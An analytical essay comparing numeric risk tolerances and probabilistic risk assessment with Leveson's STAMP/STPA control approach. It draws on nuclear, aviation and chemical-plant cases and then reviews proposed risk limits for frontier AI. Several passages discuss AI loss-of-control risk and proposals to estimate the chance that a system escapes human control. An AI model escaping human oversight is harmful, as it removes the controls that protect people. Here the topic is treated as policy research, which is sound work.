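# Systems-theoretic objections to numeric risk tolerances for frontier AI

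## Two approaches to safety: estimating risk and enforcing constraints

Governments have begun to ask frontier AI developers how they manage the risk of catastrophe. Some researchers and regulators want developers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and keep it below a fixed limit, much as nuclear regulators expect of power plants. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that likelihood is impossible to predict with any accuracy, because new systems differ too much from the old ones that supplied the data. She and the engineers who follow her prefer to identify what a system must never do and build controls that prevent it.

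The catastrophes in question would cause mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Some would come from misuse: a criminal or terrorist group might use a model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Others would come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer correct. Researchers have not agreed on exactly what loss of control covers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) collects definitions that range from a temporary departure from intended behavior to a permanent loss of human oversight. Temporary departures are common and a permanent loss has never happened, so any numeric estimate of the risk has to specify which is meant. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks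 for similar work on "systemic" risks, but neither text yet defines loss of control in a form that an analyst could apply.

### Risk, hazard and risk tolerance

By "risk" most safety engineers mean how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be. The standard reference is Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who wrote when nuclear reactors were the great public controversy about risk. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible accident then gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

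R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked "probability times consequence", the common shorthand for risk. Multiplying makes a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people equal to the certain death of one person, and hardly anyone regards the two as the same. So they kept probability and consequence separate and drew a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

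A risk tolerance (some writers say "risk threshold") sets a limit on that curve by stating the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, for example one in a million per year for an accident that kills a thousand people. Because the limit applies to only one level of severity, a plant can meet it and still be too dangerous at another.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply this definition to AI. In one arrangement they sketch, developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances set in advance. They also warn that a high score on a test of hacking skill is only an input to a risk model, and that an analyst still has to ask who would use the skill, against which targets and with what damage.

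Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Leveson's school uses a narrower definition that is easier to engineer with. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, whether anybody dies depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers can do little about either, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. Two aircraft flying too close together are also a hazard, but an aircraft in flight is not, even though flights can end in a loss, because nobody wants to prevent flying.

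### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the usual method for estimating the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which first developed such assessments for power plants in the 1970s, explains the procedure in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Analysts choose an outcome to avoid, which for a reactor is chiefly damage to the core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one occurs. An event tree then traces the plant's response to an initiating event. A fault tree starts with the breakdown of a protective system and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it.

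A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that pressure surges in a chemical reactor about once in ten years, and that two devices protect the vessel. Tests show that the relief valve sticks on 1 demand in 100 and that the automatic shutdown does not trigger on 1 demand in 50. The vessel ruptures only if both let it down, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate and the analyst multiplies:

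0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

With 0.1 surges a year, the estimated frequency of rupture is 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years.

The multiplication is only right if the two failures are independent. Now suppose that both devices take their reading from the same pressure sensor, and that the sensor is faulty on 1 demand in 1,000. Protection disappears if the valve and the shutdown both fail, or if the sensor does. An OR gate calls for addition (the overlap is small enough to ignore):

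0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012

The shared part makes a rupture six times as likely, raising the estimate to 0.00012 a year, or about once in 8,300 years. The plant would meet a tolerance of one in 10,000 per year under the first calculation but not the second.

The NRC's analysts give particular attention to shared causes of this kind. They also estimate the probability of human mistakes, based on training, procedures and working conditions. Their analysis produces a range of values for each outcome. The range is narrowest for core damage, wider for the release of radioactive material, and widest for deaths and economic losses, which depend on things like the weather. Anyone applying a tolerance therefore also has to decide whether to compare it with the average or a more pessimistic value.

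### STAMP and safety as a control problem

PRA represents an accident as a chain of events, each with its own probability. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), instead treats safety as a control problem, in which losses occur because the controls on a system did not keep its behavior within safe limits (Leveson, 2026, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*). STAMP is based on systems theory, which engineers adopted after the Second World War for machines too complex to understand one part at a time. In this view, safety is a property of the whole system. A valve that works perfectly when tested on its own may still be dangerous in a chemical plant because of how it affects the equipment around it.

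A safety constraint is a condition that the system's behavior must always satisfy, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. Each constraint needs a controller, Leveson's term for whatever enforces it, such as an operator, a computer program, a manager or a government inspector. The controller takes control actions (opening a valve, refusing a permit) and gets feedback on their effects. It also has a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which in a human is a set of beliefs and in a program may be the values of a few variables. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the process model becomes inaccurate, and a competent operator who wrongly thinks the pressure is normal may do something dangerous.

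These loops of action and feedback are arranged in levels to form a control structure. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. In a typical industry, managers oversee the people who run the equipment and regulators oversee the managers, with rules and standards passing down and reports passing up. The structure also includes the equipment's designers, who need to tell its users what conditions they assumed. Leveson uses "control" very broadly, to include pressure relief valves, maintenance procedures, laws and company habits, as far as they actually constrain what happens.

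*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the model to AI. On this account, if a system that had such controls is now operating outside its safety constraints, control has been lost, more or less by definition. This would include an exploding chemical reactor, so it is much broader than what most AI researchers mean by loss of control.

### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

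On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017) uses STAMP to analyze the accident, based on the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

Workers had replaced the reactor's catalyst pellets during a short maintenance stop, and operators were warming the unit with liquid ethylbenzene before restarting it. The nitrogen flow was too low and the ethylbenzene flow unsteady, which left some pellets dry. In the dry zones, the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst, with too little liquid to carry the heat away. Hotspots formed, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them. The heat set off further reactions that gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, and an automatic device closed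 the line to the flare, where the plant burned off its waste gas. The device was designed to do this to keep liquid out, but closing the line also trapped the gas, and the pressure climbed faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor burst, and the separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed 800 meters away, and two people were hurt.

Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels themselves gave way. The relief devices were too small for so fast a rise in pressure, but they worked as designed.

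The operators kept adding heat because their process model was wrong. They had no training in starting up the unit, and the automated control system, set up for normal running, gave them little help. They thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. The instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the restart was going slowly and added heat. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, so nobody thought a runaway reaction was possible. KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, traces that belief to a 1977 test on the catalyst used at the time. Shell later used an improved catalyst and did not repeat the test. Other Shell installations had already had similar incidents, though without an explosion. The regulators were short of resources and mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.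 In 2019 a court fined Shell for not taking sufficient measures, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

Leveson bases her account of the physical events on the official investigation. Her account of Shell's management is less reliable because she had to guess at much of the company's organization, and she says her diagram of it almost certainly differs from the real structure.

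### Random failures, design hazards and organizational hazards

Engineers can estimate how often components fail at random by testing many of them. Testing enough valves of one type, for example, shows how often they corrode and stick, which gives a figure like the 1 in 100 above. The device that closed the flare line at Moerdijk had no such rate, because it would have closed the line every time the liquid rose that high. This was a design hazard, which arises from a flaw in requirements, design or (for an AI model) training rather than from a part breaking or wearing out. The unrepeated catalyst test was an organizational hazard, which arises from the way people arrange decisions, incentives, oversight and responsibilities.

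Most software accidents fall under design hazards. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Unfolding the landing legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the program, running as written, shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

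The categories overlap. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig's blowout preventer had redundant parts to make it very reliable, but the people in charge put off replacing its batteries. The flat battery was a component failure that resulted from a decision about money and time, and such a decision can weaken several backups at once.

An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, do not wear out like physical parts. Developers set them by fitting the model to enormous amounts of data and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. When a model does something dangerous, the cause will nearly always be its training, the software around it, or the company's decisions about testing and release. So the dispute over whether anyone can credibly estimate the probability of design and organizational hazards covers most of what could go wrong with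 frontier AI.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is only a model of how accidents happen. The method that engineers build on it to find hazards in advance is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then invert each hazard into a constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".
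2. **Model the control structure.** They draw who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because it causes a hazard, because it is needed and does not come, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. At Moerdijk the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not use the manual trip switches.
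4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts ask why a controller might act in that way, or why a correct action might have no effect. Missing feedback, a false process model and a design error are all possible reasons, and so is an ordinary broken part.

STPA's steps neither require probabilities nor rule them out. Touzet and colleagues count STPA among the tools for building scenarios. An analyst can then attach estimates to those scenarios, so a company can use STPA without sharing Leveson's doubts about numbers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI and studies the larger system around a model, because the model alone does not determine what harm follows.

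Leveson's best evidence that STPA is good at finding hazards is a 2022 comparison at a fertilizer plant by Kamran Jamal and colleagues. One expert team had examined a unit there with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from intended operating conditions. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, applied STPA to the same design information and found the flaw with less than half the people and in less than half the time. The comparison covers one unit in one plant, and Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. It also compares two ways of finding hazards, so it provides little evidence about whether estimating their probability is worthwhile.

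### Two meanings of risk

Leveson has not only offered a new method but also redefined risk. In 2026 she wrote that risk in STAMP is "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints on system behavior", a definition that no longer includes probability or severity.

The Moerdijk accident shows how much Leveson's definition of risk differs from Kaplan and Garrick's, which makes risk relative to the observer. They give the example of a man who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. On that definition, analysts who believed ethylbenzene was harmless could have put the risk of a runaway reaction close to zero without any error in their arithmetic, while an analyst who had heard about the incidents at other Shell installations would have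 put it much higher. On Leveson's definition, the risk at Moerdijk went up when the catalyst changed and no control existed to catch the change. People's beliefs at the time matter only as one more thing the controls should have corrected.

A regulator can also set a limit on a probability or use it to compare a reactor with a dam, but the effectiveness of a set of controls has no unit. Leveson judges it by examining the control structure to see what enforces each constraint and what feedback would reveal a lapse. If a regulator tells an AI developer to show that its risk is low, the developer could answer with an estimate of one in a million per year, or with a list of its constraints and the people and mechanisms that enforce each one. A numeric risk tolerance can be applied only to the estimate.

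## Numeric risk tolerances in nuclear power and aviation

Proposals to put a numeric limit on the risk from frontier AI borrow from aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have used such numbers for decades. The best known is aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion probability per flight hour, which applies to each kind of equipment failure that would bring down an airliner, not to crashes overall. The regulators who derived it assumed that an airliner could have a hundred such kinds of failure.

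### One in a billion per flight hour

US regulations for large airplanes require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and they do not allow a single failure to cause one. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft, such as the pilots losing all control of the tail. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, which usually means losing the airplane. The regulations define "extremely improbable" only in words, as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a given type.

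The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds the number in its guidance to manufacturers. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the latest revision of that guidance, the agency traces the figure to British regulators and their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10 percent of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, so systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
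3. Checking that all the systems hazards on an aircraft added up to less than 10⁻⁷ was impractical. The regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Only the first step is based on accident records. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and the hundred conditions were a theoretical number that made the arithmetic manageable.

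If 5,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 375 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would then happen 0.375 times on average, so most likely never, which fits the definition in words. If the type had 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer about 37 catastrophes. In practice, many conditions are presumably well below the limit. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and has kept it since the 1980s because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record.

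Manufacturers reach such small numbers by multiplying failure probabilities. If three separate systems can each do the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and a shared part can make them dependent, as the pressure sensor did in the chemical reactor. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Manufacturers also have to consider hidden failures, because a backup that has already failed gives no protection. One accepted practice is to keep the chance that a backup has failed unnoticed below 1 in 1,000, so crews or mechanics would have to check a part that fails once in 100,000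 hours at least every 100 hours.

The requirement that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable is binding, but the numeric limit of one in a billion is advisory. Manufacturers may propose other ways to show compliance, and the FAA accepts calculated results up to about three times the limit because data on component failures are imprecise. If experience shows that a failure condition can happen, even a calculated probability below the limit does not make the design acceptable.

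### Software, crews and evacuations

The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, which includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error can cause failures but does not count as one, and it has no failure rate to multiply. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between random failures and design hazards.

In a simple system, engineers can find design errors by testing everything the system can do. The FAA considers this impossible or impractical for complex systems, so manufacturers may use "development assurance" instead. They write down what each system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, the FAA recognizes an industry standard called DO-178. An engineer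 following such practices on the Mars Polar Lander would have had a fair chance of noticing that the requirements didn't cover false touchdown signals. But development assurance only provides confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. It doesn't produce a probability that engineers can combine with the failure rate of a part such as a hydraulic pump. It is also fallible, and airplanes have crashed in ways that their safety calculations had nearly ruled out.

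The FAA also does not assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics, because it does not consider this feasible at present. Manufacturers must instead show that the crew will notice a warning and have time to act on it. The NRC, by contrast, does estimate the probability of operators' mistakes. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the probability requirement too, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate how likely each kind is. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The analysis does not cover sabotage.

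### British limits for nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers the risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year for a person living nearby, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million per year. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. These limits cannot be compared directly with a figure for how often a reactor core melts, because they concern a person's death and most core damage kills nobody outside the plant.

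The numbers appear in the ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which guides the regulator's inspectors. The upper one was called a Basic Safety Limit until a revision around 2007, when, according to the consultancy Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, the regulator renamed it a Basic Safety Level and reclassified every criterion that was not already a legal limit as a target. The lower one is the Basic Safety Objective. The ONR does not prescribe how an operator must meet them. The operator writes a "safety case", a documented argument that the plant is safe enough, and the ONR then decides whether to give permission. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new British reactor, treats meeting the lower target as support for the claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so the calculation is one part of a larger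 argument. The ONR has put a 2026 edition of its principles out for consultation.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

American officials estimated the probability of a major reactor accident long before they had a method for calculating it. In 1957, for a study of worst-case reactor accidents, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability near one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1966 General Electric also reached one in a million, by assuming that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail, that each would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplying the three probabilities.

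Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took some 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They worked through thousands of accident paths with event trees and fault trees, using data on pumps, pipes, valves and operators' mistakes. They put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the probabilities of deaths outside the plant much lower. They estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteorite was.

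Commercial reactors of these types had then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, a record much too short to check the estimate. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, twenty times the estimate, there would have been an 82 percent chance of no melt in that time. Rasmussen's team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

Congressman Morris Udall and other critics were unconvinced, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probability of core melt was too high or too low. They were sure that its margin of error was too narrow, partly because the data were thin and the statistics poor, but could not say by how much. Some assumptions had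 probably raised the estimate. For instance, Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other flaws may have lowered it, because the study treated failures with a common cause inadequately and might not have covered every important kind of accident. The group pointed out that a list of possible accidents can never be mathematically complete, and that an analyst can at most show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing accidents add little to the risk.

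The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was a later example of a common cause, disabling 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Lewis's group nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, wherever there were enough data or expertise to supply credible subjective probabilities. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability far below what experience had already established. The industry disputed whether the study's number was too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study had most likely erred in the other direction, with an average estimate 12 times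 too high. But it also found that the study's error bars were 13 times too small, so it agreed with Lewis on the main point, that the study had understated its uncertainty.

The NRC (1979) accepted the criticisms in January of that year. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had misled the public about how certain the results were, and stated that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare one design or accident sequence with another, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. A comparison can be valid despite considerable error in the absolute numbers, provided that the error affects both sides alike.

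### The American safety goals of 1986

Ten weeks after that statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numeric goals in May 1979, and the commissioners adopted a final version seven years later. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes the argument over successive drafts of the goals.

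The 1986 policy begins with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numeric objectives show whether plants meet them:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
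- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in any kind of accident at 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the first objective allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million.

Estimates of deaths are much less certain than estimates of core damage, so the NRC also wanted simpler figures for the plant itself. In 1986 the commissioners proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1990 they endorsed a core damage benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which had appeared in an earlier draft of the goals.

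The release figure did not work well because nobody could agree on what counted as "large". After years of trying, staff reported in 1993 that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. They gave up on a definition and replaced the figure with a second benchmark alongside the one for core damage. It limits the chance that the containment building fails, if the core is damaged, to 1 in 10. Multiplied together, the two benchmarks allow a containment failure with core damage about once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the release figure did.

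Plants do not have to meet any of these figures to get a license, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that PRA results were still too uncertain for that. The NRC official William Travers told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the policy was not a regulation, though it did influence regulation. The NRC uses the figures mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough and whether to order improvements at existing plants. A change that would lower the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as a substantial gain in safety, and the NRC then considers whether it is worth the cost.

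To get a license, an operator must comply with the NRC's regulations, which predate the goals. Engineers in the 1950s could not calculate the probability of an accident, so they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed plants to cope with them. They also put several barriers in the way of a release of radioactive material, a policy called defense in depth. The regulations still require wide margins in design, construction, testing and operation. A plant needs a containment building and emergency plans even if its owner calculates that the core will never melt, and regulators prefer sites away from large populations.

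The NRC's 1983 trial goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the agency saw no basis for measuring the risk. It promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Some feared AI catastrophes also involve somebody who intends harm, and the nuclear goals offer no numeric precedent for these.

### Predicted and observed core damage

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, enough to check predicted accident rates against experience. The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight reactors that suffered core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima (2011). That is one per 1,906 reactor-years, a rate about five times the NRC's benchmark and ten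 times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. The Reactor Safety Study, however, covered only American water-cooled reactors, and the reactors at Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent were quite different from these.

Raju's main target is the figures that manufacturers gave for newer designs:

| Source of the figure | Core damage, one per |
|---|---|
| Observed, eight reactors | 1,906 reactor-years |
| Observed, Fukushima counted once | 2,541 reactor-years |
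| NRC benchmark | 10,000 reactor-years |
| Reactor Safety Study | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Areva, for its EPR | 1.4 million reactor-years |
| Westinghouse, for its AP1000 | 2 million reactor-years |
| Indian operator, for Russian VVERs at Kudankulam | 10 million reactor-years |

If the whole fleet had matched the safety level in the last row, the expected number of damaged cores by 2012 would have been 0.0015. Raju starts with no preference among possible accident rates, applies Bayes' theorem to the eight accidents, and gets a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. He finds that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time or varied a good deal between regions.

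I would not read this as a refutation of the manufacturers, because Raju is comparing the record of old reactors with predictions for new ones, and neither the EPR nor the AP1000 had generated any power by 2012. He shows that the fleet as a whole was nowhere near as safe as the new designs are predicted to be. That is a good reason to doubt the predictions, but it doesn't establish the right figure. The NRC gave a more modest warning in a study of five American plants done after Rasmussen's. It advised caution with core-damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000, because the analysis may have missed something. By then, operating experience had revealed accident paths that Rasmussen's team had not properly recognized, such as the failure of seals on the coolant pumps, as well as new ways to bring a reactor in trouble back under control.

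Analysts disagree about which accidents to count. Raju leaves out experimental reactors and includes only accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel. He counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total reactor-years. But one tsunami caused all three, and his model assumes that accidents are independent. Counting them as one would make little difference compared with a gap of several hundredfold or more.

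A more important question is whether past accidents are a good guide to present risk. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also arrives at about one core melt in 1,900 reactor-years, from ten melts that include research reactors, but argues that today's risk is much lower because most of them happened early and the industry has learned since. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, avoid relying on a handful of melts by studying precursors, events that could have led to core damage but did not. They find, mainly for Western second-generation reactors, big improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate close to what the plants' own risk assessments predict. This is the best evidence that the predictions have become realistic, but it isn't fully independent, because the study uses parts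 of the same risk assessment method to estimate how close each precursor came to a melt.

### What made the numbers workable

Regulators could use these numeric tolerances partly because they had a record to compare them with. British regulators started from the existing airliner crash rate, and engineers estimate the failure rate of a valve or a generator from many similar parts in service. After 15,000 reactor-years of operation, the accident record can at least show that a prediction was wrong.

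An operating record helps estimate a new system's risk only if the new system resembles the old ones. The FAA lets manufacturers support their assumptions with experience of identical or similar systems, after allowing for differences in design and use. For systems too new for that, it expects extra caution in the analysis or the design, which the manufacturer can relax once it has service data. Rasmussen's team similarly warned readers not to multiply its 1 in 20,000 estimate by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because those reactors would differ from the ones it had studied.

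It also helped that the regulator chose the limit. Rasmussen's team refused to judge what risk was acceptable and left that to a broader part of society. The companies that would have to meet the limit wanted a looser one. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed limiting an individual's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, roughly 16 times what the NRC's 0.1 percent rule allows for prompt deaths. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, though with a far stricter target for designers. These comparisons are rough because the definitions differ.

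Supporters of numeric tolerances for AI can reply that people proposed limits for nuclear power before it had much of an operating record. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a criterion that set an acceptable frequency for each size of release, and in 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Concorde was also an unfamiliar kind of airplane. A regulator can choose a limit early, since deciding how much risk to accept does not require knowing how much there is. Finding out whether a plant met the limit was much harder. The first thorough estimate came after 200 reactor-years, and the NRC disowned its overall result within four years. During this time the plants ran under fixed design rules. In 1990, with far more experience and better methods, the commissioners still would not make a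 license depend on the number.

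## Numeric tolerances proposed for frontier AI

No developer yet has to meet a numeric limit on the risk from frontier AI. The proposals range from a single figure for the risk of human extinction to templates that leave regulators to fill in the numbers. They also differ on whether a developer that exceeds the limit must stop or need only take the result into account.

### Limits on the chance of extinction

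Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants governments to limit the chance that AI causes human extinction. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (2025), he argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In December 2025, he testified ahead of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and put the limit at about one in 100 million per year, using the background risk from asteroids as his benchmark, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

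Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 percent. Russell concludes that current systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His limit is per year, but their figures are overall chances, so the multiple depends on how many years the chance is spread over. Russell's multiple is right for a 10 percent chance spread evenly over a century, or 0.1 percent a year. If the same chance were spread over a decade, the multiple would be ten times larger.

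Russell's starting point, one in ten million, is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It matches the Indian operator's prediction for its reactors at Kudankulam. If he had started from the NRC's benchmark and again made extinction 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. In a world of eight billion people, that is an average of 8,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, compared with 8 to 80 under his actual limit. The factor of 10 to 100 is hard to defend in either case, because most core damage kills nobody outside the plant.

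Scaling by the number of deaths gives a far lower limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about physics experiments, starts from British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would kill roughly a billion times as many people, so the matching limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The paper argues for a limit well below that, because people are more averse to one enormous loss than to many small ones. Such a limit is at least ten million times stricter than the looser end of Russell's range, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show any AI system met it.

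PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before each release of a highly advanced system, the developer would have to calculate the chance that it escapes human control. The precedent is a calculation by the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after putting the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark estimated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent. If Compton's figure became the limit for a single release, the yearly risk would still grow with the number of releases. Ten releases a year would bring it to one in 300,000, over 300 times the looser end of Russell's range.

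Russell doubts that anyone can estimate the risk. When a lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on it, he answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. His limit therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to give good reasons to think the risk is that low. In his view, nothing they have said comes close. For now this would have much the same effect as a ban, and in October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he also asks governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which would mean separate limits for lesser harms.

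### Thresholds that inform a decision

A company cannot tell from a limit on extinction risk whether to release a particular model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, focus on how to connect such limits to release decisions and do not propose specific numbers. In their example, a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance of a cybercrime that does X dollars of damage. They want companies to start experimenting with such thresholds, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose X and Y.

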